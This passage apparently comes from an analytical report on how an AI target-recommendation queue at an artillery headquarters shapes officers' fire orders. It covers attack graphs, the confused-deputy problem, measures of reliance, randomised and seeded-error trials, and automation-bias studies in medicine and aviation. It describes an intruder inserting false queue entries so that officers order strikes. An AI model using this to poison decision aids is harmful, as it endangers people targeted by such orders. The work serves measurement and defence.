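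The test also included users, simulated by scripts. Sommestad and Sandström modelled the scripts' activity on the records of 17 office workers, so the scripts sent mail and browsed the web at a realistic pace. The scripts also clicked every link and opened every attachment they received, and Sommestad and Sandström labelled their machines "incompetent" to match. Because the label was correct by design, the test does not show how well attack graphs predict the behaviour of real people. It does show that predictions can fail even when software engineers maintain public databases of the relevant weaknesses, and no such database exists for artillery officers.

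Socio-technical models give people a larger role. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023) describes work based on the TREsPASS model, a graph of locations, assets and actors, the connections between them, and the rules on who may enter or use what. Software derives possible attacks from the conditions an agent must meet to gain access to an asset, which may include gaining access to another asset first. For example, a thief might need a key card to enter the room where a server is kept. Researchers on social engineering have also built attack graphs in which tricking an employee takes the place of exploiting a software weakness, so an intruder could get in by telephoning the help desk instead of using a flaw in the login page.

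Other models combine physical security, digital security and staff awareness. One of their examples is the "road apple" attack, in which an intruder leaves an infected memory stick for an employee to find and plug in. This is closer to the case of the queue than a stolen password is, because the employee uses her own lawful access to carry the stick into the building. But the attack still depends on running the intruder's software inside. These models mostly represent people who are tricked into giving access, while the intruder in the artillery headquarters never needs more access than he started with. The officer keeps her password to herself, follows her procedures and gives an order within her authority, based on bad advice.

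### Adding a human link with a probability

An obvious objection is that the analyst could simply add the missing link. MulVAL allows this. According to the documentation that Zhang and Ou (2016), in *MulVAL*, wrote for the software, users can load their own rules alongside the standard ones, and Tayouri and colleagues found 38 papers that had added rules. A rule for the queue could look like this, with the conclusion on the first line and the conditions below it:

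```
canOrderFire(Attacker, Battery) :-
    canWrite(Attacker, Queue),
    reads(Officer, Queue),
    mayOrderFire(Officer, Battery).
```

With this rule, MulVAL proves that the intruder can reach all four batteries. That is the same upper limit as in the permission graph with its read links reversed, so the analyst still needs a probability. A *Bayesian attack graph* can include one, because each link has a table that gives the probability of the next step under each combination of earlier conditions. The objection is therefore right about what a graph can represent.

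The probability that an officer follows a false entry is hard to obtain. MulVAL's own risk calculation uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates weaknesses in software and doesn't cover officers' behavior. The probability has to come from observing what people do, and later sections report what experiments have measured.

A single acceptance rate for each officer would not be enough, because acceptance varies with the message, the workload and the officer's past experience of the system. Suppose the analyst distinguishes five types of target, three levels of workload and four grades of recent experience. That gives 60 combinations, and observing thirty decisions in each would require 1,800 decisions from one officer. The analyst could fit a statistical model to fewer decisions by assuming, for example, that workload has the same effect for every type of target, but somebody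 would have to check that assumption against real behaviour.

The analyst could also easily enter the wrong number. For the night with ten entries, 0.8 would be the officer's approval rate, but the queue raised the probability of a strike by only 0.3, from 0.5 without the recommendation to 0.8 with it. A Bayesian table can hold both probabilities, but an analyst used to attack graphs may leave the probability without the recommendation at zero, because an intruder who does not attack a server gains no access to it.

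A Bayesian attack graph also has trouble representing trust, because it cannot contain loops, and the officer's trust both affects what she does with an entry and depends on how earlier entries turned out. The analyst can avoid the loop by giving the officer a separate node for each entry, so that the result of the first strike feeds into her decision on the second. The graph then becomes a model of one officer's behaviour over time, with the network as a small part of it. Such a model may well be worth building, but nearly all the effort goes into the behavioural data. The ordinary graph is still useful for listing the recipients and the units each can command, which any estimate for a whole force also needs.

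### The confused deputy

Two older ideas from computer security describe the officer's situation better than a stolen account does. Norm Hardy named one of them in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The operators let it write to a system directory so that it could keep statistics on its own use there. The same directory held the customers' billing records. Users could choose the file where the compiler saved debugging information, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the bills.

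The user had no permission to write to the billing file and never gained it. The compiler did, and the system checked the compiler's permission when it opened the file. The compiler thus used authority from one source to carry out a request from another. The officer with the queue is in a similar position. Her authority to fire comes from her commander, the target comes from the queue, and the gun crews check only that the order is hers. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, maintains a public list of software weaknesses. It includes a related weakness, in which a protection mechanism relies on inputs that an attacker can change. MITRE warns that such a change may go undetected and can allow important security checks to be bypassed.

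Hardy's remedy was to have each request carry its own authority. A user who wants output in a certain file must give the compiler the right to write to that file, which the user in his example didn't have. At the headquarters, this remedy would make the queue useless. An entry could lead to a strike only if the decision-support system itself had the right to order one, but the force wants the officer to use her own authority to act on good recommendations. The comparison is also imperfect, because the compiler wrote to whatever file the user named, whereas the officer can look at the drone feed and refuse. The confused deputy explains how a system with no permission to fire can cause a strike without breaking any access rule, but it doesn't predict how often this will happen.

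### Integrity rules and human approval

The other idea comes from information-flow security, which tracks where data go and what they affect. Each piece of data has an integrity label that shows how far the organisation trusts its source. In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba set out the basic rule that low-integrity data must not influence anything of higher integrity. Anything computed from several inputs can be no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy of them. If a target entry combines a reliable radar track with an intercepted call that the enemy could have faked, the whole entry has low integrity.

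This analysis follows influence, so it continues past the queue. The entry affects the officer's decision, which produces a fire order, and that order must have high integrity because the gun crew acts on it. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid her to use the queue at all. Practical systems therefore allow an exception called *endorsement*, in which a trusted person or program checks low-integrity data and raises its integrity level. The officer's approval is an endorsement. It turns the software's suggestion into an order, which the gun crew has no reason to trust less than one based on her own observers' reports.

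The mandatory approval gate in the Brazilian design works the same way. In such a system, the whole defence against false data depends on the quality of the check. The label does not record that quality, so an entry has the same status whether the officer studied it for ten minutes or clicked "accept" after two seconds.

Some desktop security software likewise treats a person's action as a sign that an operation is safe. *The User is Not the Enemy* presents a Windows design that gives a program access to files based on how the user interacts with its interface. If she chooses a document from a menu, the program may open it, but malware that tries to open the same document without her action is blocked. This makes sense when the user has her own reason for choosing the document. It would offer much less protection if the suspect program had written the menu and put one document at the top,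 labelled 94 per cent confidence, roughly as a target queue does.

Integrity rules identify where a person turns untrusted data into a trusted order. An estimate of indirect reach needs data on how people behave at these points.

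## How can a system's influence on a human decision be measured?

Suppose the artillery officer works through her ten entries in an exercise whose staff know what is really at each location. For each entry, before she sees any advice, she watches drone video of the location, estimates the chance that it holds a rocket launcher and notes whether she would fire. Her rule is to fire if the chance is at least 60 per cent. She then sees the system's advice and can revise her estimate before she decides. The system recommends firing on all ten targets and shows 90 per cent confidence each time. In these invented figures, as on the earlier night, she would have fired on five targets without the advice and fires on eight with it.

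| Entry | Launcher there? | First estimate | First choice | Final estimate | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | Fire | 85% | Fire |
| 2 | Yes | 70% | Fire | 80% | Fire |
| 3 | Yes | 90% | Fire | 90% | Fire |
| 4 | Yes | 60% | Fire | 75% | Fire |
| 5 | No | 80% | Fire | 90% | Fire |
| 6 | Yes | 40% | Hold | 70% | Fire |
| 7 | Yes | 40% | Hold | 45% | Hold |
| 8 | No | 40% | Hold | 80% | Fire |
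| 9 | No | 30% | Hold | 60% | Fire |
| 10 | No | 10% | Hold | 10% | Hold |

Researchers can reduce such a record to one number in several ways. The formulas below for agreement and switching follow *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

| Measure | Formula | This night | Result |
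|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final choices that match the advice ÷ all choices | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
| Switching rate | Choices changed to match the advice ÷ first choices that differed from it | 3 ÷ 5 | 60% |
| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (system's estimate − first estimate), averaged over entries | 4.5 ÷ 9 | 0.5 |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first choices corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first choices that met right advice | 1 ÷ 2 | 50% |
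| Relative self-reliance | Right first choices kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first choices that met wrong advice | 1 ÷ 3 | 33% |
| Causal effect of a recommendation | Probability of firing when recommended − probability when not recommended | 0.8 − 0.5 | 0.3 |

### What each measure picks up

The 80 per cent agreement rate includes entries 1 to 5, which the officer had already chosen to fire on. If she had chosen all eight targets beforehand, the rate would be the same, even though the system would have had no influence. Any two competent judges of drone video will agree on most targets even if they never communicate.

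The switching rate measures how often the officer gives way when she and the system initially disagree. It leaves out the entries on which they agreed from the start because, as *Knowing About Knowing* explains, such cases do not clearly show reliance. To calculate how many orders changed, an analyst also needs to know how often they disagreed. On this night they disagreed on half the entries and she switched on 60 per cent of those, so 30 per cent of the orders changed. An officer who disagreed with the system on one entry in a hundred, and gave way on it, would have a switching rate of 100 per cent even though the system had changed only one order.

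Weight of advice measures how far her estimate moved towards the system's, from 0 if she ignored the system's estimate to 1 if she adopted it. It is undefined for entry 3, where she and the system gave the same estimate. On entry 5 the weight is 1 because she moved the whole way from 80 to 90 per cent, but she was going to fire anyway. On entry 9 the weight is only 0.5, yet that movement took her past her threshold and changed the order. The measure suits a recipient who passes on an estimate, such as an analyst who forecasts civilian harm, better than one who gives a yes-or-no order.

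Two measures divide the disagreements by who was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of her mistakes that the officer corrected when the system was right, which was one of two (entries 6 and 7). Relative self-reliance is the share of her sound judgements that she kept when the system was wrong, which was one of three (entries 8, 9 and 10). Good judgement requires a high score on both. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

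Neither measure counts entry 5, where she and the system made the same mistake. As Raees and Papangelis show in their comparison of definitions, a traditional measure of over-reliance does count it, because she acted on wrong advice. The two measures also miss cases where an officer distrusts the queue so much that she drops a good target once it appears there.

A system can influence two people equally even if one judges its recommendations better than the other. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and treats the ability to tell good advice from bad separately. Suppose two officers each accept six of these ten entries, and neither would have fired on any of them without the system. One accepts exactly the six real launchers, while the other picks six at random and on average shells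 2.4 places that hold no launcher. The system's indirect reach through each officer is six missions.

Only the causal effect matches the definition of indirect reach. Its value of 0.3 over ten entries gives the three extra fire missions, provided that the officer's first choices are what she would have done without the system. They may not be, because the staff had to show her each location to ask for her first choice, and on a real night she might have looked there only because of the queue. If she would never have found two of the five targets she first chose to fire on, she would have fired on three without the system, and the effect would be 0.5. Asking for a first judgement therefore tends to miss the influence a system has by directing attention.

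"When not recommended" can also mean either that the system gave no advice or that it advised against acting. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) model what a person would decide after advice to act, advice not to act and no advice. Suppose an officer fires on 80 per cent of targets when the system recommends it, 50 per cent when it gives no advice and 20 per cent when it recommends holding fire. A recommendation to fire then raises the firing rate by 30 percentage points compared with no advice and 60 points compared with advice to hold fire. Indirect reach uses the first figure, because the question is what would have happened without the system. The second figure shows how much somebody who controls the advice could change the officer's decisions.

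McLaughlin and Spiess add the assumption of monotonicity, that a recommendation can move a person only towards the recommended action. Under this assumption, an effect of 0.3 means that the advice changed three decisions in ten. If the assumption is false, the same effect could come from advice that moved an officer towards the recommendation on four targets in ten and away from it on one, changing five decisions. An officer with strong algorithm aversion might well violate the assumption, and an average effect near zero could then come from many changes that cancel out.

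### Three denominators for the same mistakes

The wrong-advice acceptance rate depends on which cases go into the denominator. The system was wrong about entries 5, 8, 9 and 10, and the officer fired on 5, 8 and 9.

- Over all ten decisions, her rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30 per cent.
- Over the four wrong recommendations, it is 3 ÷ 4, or 75 per cent.
- Over the three wrong recommendations on which she was right at first, it is 2 ÷ 3, or 67 per cent. Entry 5 drops out of both halves of the fraction.

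Dividing by all decisions mixes her behaviour with the system's accuracy. If the system were wrong once in a hundred entries, an officer who approved everything would have a rate of 1 per cent and would look careful. Dividing by wrong recommendations shows how likely a false entry is to end in a strike. But it includes targets she would have fired on anyway, and entry 5 may be one of them, since her observers may have reported it too. The last denominator isolates the harm the advice did to sound judgement, but it requires a record of her first judgement and leaves out people who would have made the mistake unaided.

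A real study shows how far the figures can spread. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after they saw an AI system's answer. In 17 cases a physician abandoned a right answer after seeing a wrong one. That is 2 per cent of all 736 decisions, 18 per cent of the 92 cases with wrong advice, and 35 per cent of the 48 cases in which the advice was wrong and the physician had been right. (The study reports the 17, the 48 and the 736 directly or in its subgroups, and the 92 follows from its other counts.)

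A critic could even quote 66 per cent, since the physician's final answer was wrong in 61 of those 92 cases, but in 44 of the 61 the first answer had been wrong too. The same counts include six cases where physicians abandoned a right answer that the system had agreed with, which no measure of deference would pick up. Such figures are comparable between experiments, including those on West Point cadets, only if their denominators match.

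### Withholding advice at random

A first judgement is an imperfect substitute for what a person would have decided without the system. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, instead randomly choose which cases come with a recommendation, then compare the decisions made with and without one.

One trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge must decide soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or demand cash bail. Software called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers computed a recommendation for all 1,891 first-arrest cases in their data but showed it to the judge in only about half of them, chosen at random.

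The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9 per cent when the judge did not. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the advice. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true increase probably lies between about 2 and 10 points.

The published counts also give the effect of each type of recommendation. When the software recommended cash bail but the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge imposed cash bail in 149 of 344 cases (43 per cent). When the judge did see it, the figure was 173 of 335 (52 per cent). Showing the judge a cash bail recommendation therefore increased the use of cash bail by about 8 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1 to 16 points. Showing a release recommendation lowered the use of cash bail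 from 15 to 11 per cent.

The design depends on several assumptions. Cases must be assigned to the advice group at random, or at least based only on factors the analyst has recorded, and every case must have some chance of being in either group. The arrestee must not learn whether the judge saw a recommendation, since knowing might change how he behaves after release. Advice in one case must not affect the decision in another.

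The last assumption would often fail in an artillery headquarters. The officer has four batteries, so if the staff withhold one entry, she may use the free battery on a target she would otherwise have left alone. Randomising whole shifts avoids most of this problem, because entries competing for the same guns then fall into the same group.

Whether advice improves decisions is harder to establish, because the judge's decision also determines what anyone can observe. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved after release on a signature. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this selective labels problem as the core problem that the method addresses.

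Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose each group has 100 arrestees, of whom 80 would stay out of trouble if released. The judge releases 64 of those 80 without advice and 60 with it. The advice must then have led to cash bail for four more harmless people. The analyst needs to know only that chance made the total about the same in both groups, not that it was 80 or which four people were affected.

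In these interim data, the recommendations changed some of the judge's decisions but did not significantly change the rate of wrong ones. Always following the software would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed.

Estimating indirect reach requires only the decisions, not their outcomes, so the selective labels problem doesn't affect it. It does affect any attempt to count how many of the changed orders were mistakes. After a strike on a suspected launcher, a drone may show what was hit, but if the officer holds fire, the vehicle drives off and nobody finds out what it was. In an exercise, the staff know what every target was, whether or not the officer fired.

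### When reliance changes with experience

When somebody uses a system every day, advice in one case probably affects their next decision. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (July 2026), Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 took such changes in behaviour into account. An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial found no carry-over between cases, but its test may have been too weak to detect it.

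Wang and Baiocchi define four effects in terms of outcomes for the patient or defendant, but the same comparisons work for the officer's orders. In this invented example, the staff of a ten-week exercise present four groups of officers with targets that hold no launcher, and the system wrongly recommends firing on these targets whenever an officer has access to it.

| Officers' access to the system | Share of false targets fired on in week 10 |
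|---|---|
| Never | 10% |
| For the first time in week 10 | 25% |
| Every week | 45% |
| Weeks 1 to 9, then withdrawn | 15% |

The *immediate effect* is the difference between officers who see the system for the first time and those who never see it, which is 15 points. The *habituation effect* is the difference between long-standing and first-time users, which is 20 points. Their sum is the *global effect* of 35 points, which a force would experience after adopting the system permanently. The *skilling effect* is the difference between officers who have lost the system and those who never had it. Here the officers who lost it did 5 points worse, which suggests that nine weeks of advice made them slightly worse at recognising launchers on their own.

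An experiment with newcomers would measure only the 15 points. Habituation could also reduce the system's influence, if officers learned which entries to doubt, and the same experiment would then overstate that influence in regular use. Raees and Papangelis note that most of the studies they reviewed use fixed measures for each interaction and that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops.

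Withholding individual entries at random doesn't solve this, because it also slows habituation. Suppose access to the system makes an officer 10 points more likely to follow its advice at first, and up to 20 points more as she gets used to it. With constant access, the effect settles at 30 points. If the staff withhold half the entries, her habit develops only half as far, and the comparison shows an effect of about 20 points. This follows from Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias. In their model of alert fatigue, where people lose patience with a system that makes mistakes, the same design overstates how useful the advice would be if the system were used permanently.

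The paper's alternative is a *stepped double wedge* trial, in which some people always have the system, some never do, some receive it at staggered dates, and some lose it at staggered dates. An exercise with ten periods has 20 such schedules, so it needs at least 20 officers, and more under the paper's recommended allocation.

The double wedge gives less precise estimates. In one set of simulations with growing automation bias, where past exposure mattered a great deal, it estimated the average global effect more accurately than randomised entries only with more than about 175 decision-makers. When past exposure mattered half as much, the threshold was about 833. A brigade with 20 fire-direction officers might therefore get a more accurate estimate of the average effect from randomised entries, though it could not separate the immediate effect from habituation without further assumptions.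 Officers in one headquarters also talk to each other about the system. If that changes how they use it, the staff should assign schedules to whole headquarters, which requires more headquarters.

### What a force could do in exercises

Armed forces could build four methods into exercises they already hold. Staff can record an officer's judgement before she sees the system's advice, withhold the advice at random, insert *seeded errors* (deliberately wrong recommendations, used to see whether recipients catch them), and log decision times and overrides. Each method can change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

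Recording the officer's first judgement provides the switching rate, both relative measures and the denominator of cases in which she was right at first. This is the standard method in research. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 use it, though 20 of the 22 tested lay people instead of professionals. But a person who has to commit to an answer thinks about the case first, and may then be reluctant to change her mind. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that the timing of advice, and whether people have to state their own judgement, can have an important effect on their decisions. An officer who must write down "hold" before the queue recommends "fire" will probably defer less than she would in an ordinary headquarters. The staff can test for this effect by asking for a first judgement on a random half of the entries and comparing her final orders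 on the two halves.

Withholding some of the system's entries from an officer measures its causal effect on her decisions, including the effect of directing her attention to places she would not have searched. The system has to keep running in the background and log what it would have recommended, so that staff can match the withheld entries with those shown. An officer who knows that entries may be missing could search harder than usual, which would inflate her unaided results and make the system's influence look smaller than it is.

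Seeded errors give the wrong-advice acceptance rate directly, because the staff know how many wrong recommendations each officer received. They work best when the staff also withhold some recommendations. Suppose the staff prepare 400 false targets and show the system's recommendation for only 200 of them. If officers fire on 30 of those 200 and on 10 of the other 200, the acceptance rate is 15 per cent. They would have fired on 5 per cent without the recommendation, so the wrong advice raised the rate by 10 percentage points.

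The seeded errors have to resemble mistakes that the system could plausibly make. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that a citation supported the system's wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 when they judged that none did. An obvious error, such as a launcher in the middle of a lake, will therefore produce a low acceptance rate that doesn't show how officers respond to plausible errors. The staff should also note whether the officer could have caught each error. If every source she can consult repeats it, her acceptance reflects the lack of independent information more than her attitude to the system.

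Officers who meet a seeded false entry every few minutes will soon distrust the queue. Rarer seeds disturb behaviour less but take much longer to produce a usable number. Officers who know a test is under way will also check more than they would in war. The staff must remove every seed before the exercise data reach a live system.

Logging requires the fewest resources of the four methods and is the only one that a force could use routinely in war without interfering with the advice. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) lists several such measures that researchers have used, including how quickly people accept a suggestion and how long they look at it. But an officer who approves a recommendation in two seconds may not have looked at it, or her observers may have reported the target an hour earlier. And if officers learn that commanders review the logs, some will leave an entry open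 while they do something else, or override a few inconsequential recommendations to appear independent.

The logs are more useful for checking whether an exercise's results apply elsewhere. If officers took two minutes per entry in the exercise but take ten seconds in the field, the acceptance rate from the exercise probably underestimates the rate in the field.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

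A force may hope to show that its officers accept fewer than 1 per cent of wrong recommendations. Suppose they reject every seeded error in an exercise. The true acceptance rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because with *n* independent trials the chance of seeing no acceptances is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

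Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. If none of 100 seeded errors is accepted, the upper bound on the acceptance rate is about 3 per cent. With 300 seeded errors it is about 1 per cent (the exact requirement is 299). For very small exercises the approximation is slightly too high, giving 30 per cent with ten seeds when the exact bound is 26 per cent.

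Three hundred trials is the minimum, because it assumes that officers accept no seeds. If they accept one, the force needs about 473 trials to show a rate below 1 per cent. Officers with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, well under the limit, have only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 seeds without accepting one.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but 30 seeds for each of ten officers are not equivalent to one seed for each of 300. Suppose one officer in 20 approves everything and the rest catch every error, so that the average rate is 5 per cent. Ten officers chosen at random will include no careless officers about 60 per cent of the time. The exercise would then record no acceptances in 300 seeds, and the staff would report a rate below 1 per cent when the true rate was 5 per cent. Testing more officers with fewer seeds each reduces this risk.

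If one entry in 50 is a seeded error, 300 seeded errors require 15,000 entries, or 150 days of work for an officer who handles 100 a day. A result from quiet shifts is weak evidence about busy ones, so conditions may need separate bounds. Bounds of 1 per cent for each of the 60 combinations of target type, workload and recent experience in the earlier example would take at least 18,000 seeded errors.

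Small causal effects are even harder to measure, because the analyst has to compare two rates. The 1,891 cases in Dane County gave a standard error of 2.0 points. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of cases, so estimating a similar effect with a margin of error of one point would take about 16 times as many cases, or roughly 30,000.

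## How often do people accept wrong advice from a machine?

Some of the earliest figures come from simulated cockpits. In 1992 Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire and gave pilots an automated checklist that told them to shut down the wrong engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75 per cent of these pilots did so, compared with 25 per cent of those who used a traditional checklist.

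Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer aid to people who did it without one. Skitka's report to NASA gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

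Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 per cent, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed 0.18. Judging by the group totals, students without the aid responded correctly to practically all of the six events for which it gave wrong instructions, so few of the mistakes made by following it would have happened anyway.

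The students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses to 84 for those without it, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the findings as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design. Students with the aid gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. They also underestimated the aid, judging that 82 per cent of its instructions were right when 94 per cent were, so a questionnaire would have suggested that they were wary of it.

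Three later reviews drew such findings together. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed automation bias to too much trust and listed conditions that affect it. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary, people defer more when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports their analysis, and when it does not show its confidence in each case. A target queue recommends specific actions, but many designs also show a confidence level.

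Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed medical studies and proposed counting "negative consultations", in which someone gives up a right answer after wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, put the rates in that review at 6 to 11 per cent. Lyell and Coiera (2017) showed that people defer to machines even when they have only one task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), so deference does not require divided attention, the usual explanation in aviation.

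Rosbach and colleagues credit Lyell and Coiera with the estimate that wrong advice raises the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26 per cent. This is presumably a relative increase. If so, a doctor who makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases when working alone would make about 25 with wrong advice. That effect is far smaller than the one in Skitka's experiment.

### Recent studies of doctors

The highest recent figures come from radiologists whose only task in the experiments was to read images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram, and its suggestions were right for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

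Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent, and for very experienced ones 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The comparison doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion, so they might have made some of the mistakes anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the system was simulated.

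In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating, "unremarkable", in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group apparently had only three people.

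Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. One form of DNA sequencing requires at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 aided assessments (7 per cent), an expert whose unaided estimate had been right moved to the wrong side of the threshold, and the AI's estimate was on that side too.

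Correct advice led experts to fix a wrong first answer in only 29 assessments. At the threshold, the advice therefore did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who judge a percentage by eye often give a different figure two weeks later. A second unaided round would have shown how often that happens.

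In August 2026, Chanda and colleagues reported the most encouraging of these medical results, from a dermatology study. When the AI system, CORA, was wrong, physicians who had initially been right kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6 per cent). Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the false diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

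### How much the denominator explains

The medical studies use different denominators, so their results, which appear to range from 7 per cent to 80 per cent, can be compared directly only when they share a denominator.

| Cases in the denominator | People | Share that ended in a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| All aided decisions | Pathology experts (Rosbach and colleagues) | 7% |
| All aided decisions | Physicians (Chanda and colleagues) | 2% |
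| All decisions after wrong advice | Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 80% |
| All decisions after wrong advice | Physicians (Chanda and colleagues) | 66% |
| All decisions after wrong advice | Students (Skitka) | 65% |
| All decisions after wrong advice | Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 55% |
| Wrong advice, but right without it | Inexperienced readers (aneurysm study) | 63% |
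| Wrong advice, but right without it | Physicians (Chanda and colleagues) | 35% |
| Wrong advice, but right without it | Moderately experienced readers (aneurysm study) | 22% |
| Wrong advice, but right without it | Very experienced readers (aneurysm study) | 0% |

The first two rows count only answers that changed from right to wrong after wrong advice. The aneurysm figures are net decreases in "unremarkable" ratings. They probably overstate the harm, because a reader who moved one step up the scale had not necessarily diagnosed an aneurysm.

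The pathology experts gave up right answers in 7 per cent of all aided decisions, about three times as often as the physicians, who did so in 2 per cent. The physicians' 35 per cent covers only cases where the advice was wrong. The pathology experts also had worse advice, since their AI system made substantial errors on about half the images, while CORA was wrong on one question in eight. Rosbach and colleagues do not report how often their system's estimate fell on the wrong side of the threshold. If it did so for five of the 20 images, the experts' 38 mistakes would be 27 per cent of 140 cases of wrong advice, not far from the physicians' 35 per cent.

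The gap between the radiologists and the physicians also shrinks. The physicians' 66 per cent lies between the figures for the least and most experienced radiologists, and the physicians had made most of their mistakes before they saw the advice. No one knows how many of the radiologists' mistakes also came before the advice, so the 80 per cent is an upper limit on the harm the advice did.

Different denominators therefore explain most of the difference between the headline figures. They don't explain why the rate still ranges from zero to 63 per cent in the last four rows, or why it was 65 per cent in Skitka's experiment, where people without the aid made almost no mistakes. Those differences must come from the tasks and the people, or from chance in small samples.

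### Difficulty, checking and stakes

Machines tend to go wrong on cases that people also find hard. In Chanda and colleagues' counts, physicians' first answers were right on 73 per cent of questions where CORA was right, but on only 52 per cent of those where it was wrong. A force that seeds errors at random among easy and hard targets will therefore miss part of the problem, because the system's real mistakes will be concentrated on the blurred images and half-hidden vehicles that the officer is least sure about.

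Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, also found that people rely on AI more when a case is ambiguous than when it is clearly good or bad. Reliance also tends to rise with the number of variables, and when people have to predict the future (whether a strike on a parked lorry would kill people in the farmhouse next to it) instead of describing the present (whether the lorry is a rocket launcher).

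Lyell and Coiera suggested that automation bias arises partly because a machine's output is complex to verify, so easier checking should help. But Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions even though they could check each one by glancing at a gauge they knew to be accurate. They may not have looked, since the joystick task needed constant attention, or they may have looked and believed the aid anyway.

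Jovchevski and colleagues call these two failures weak and strong automation bias. The difference affects what an army should do. Putting the drone feed next to the queue entry may help an officer who doesn't look, but not one who sees an empty field on the feed and still trusts the entry. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude cases in which people had no reasonable chance to check. They argue that if Israeli analysts had only seconds to check each Lavender target, wrongful use of the system caused the resulting deaths, not automation bias. This distinction matters for blame but doesn't change the system's indirect reach.

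The evidence on stakes is weaker, because a mistake in an experiment harms nobody. Ziadeh and Knoche note that many studies recruit workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and ask them, for example, whether a criminal will reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they may accept advice that they would check if the outcome mattered to them. High stakes probably make people accept wrong advice less often, but in the electrocardiogram study, clinicians with real patients still accepted a quarter of the false diagnoses.

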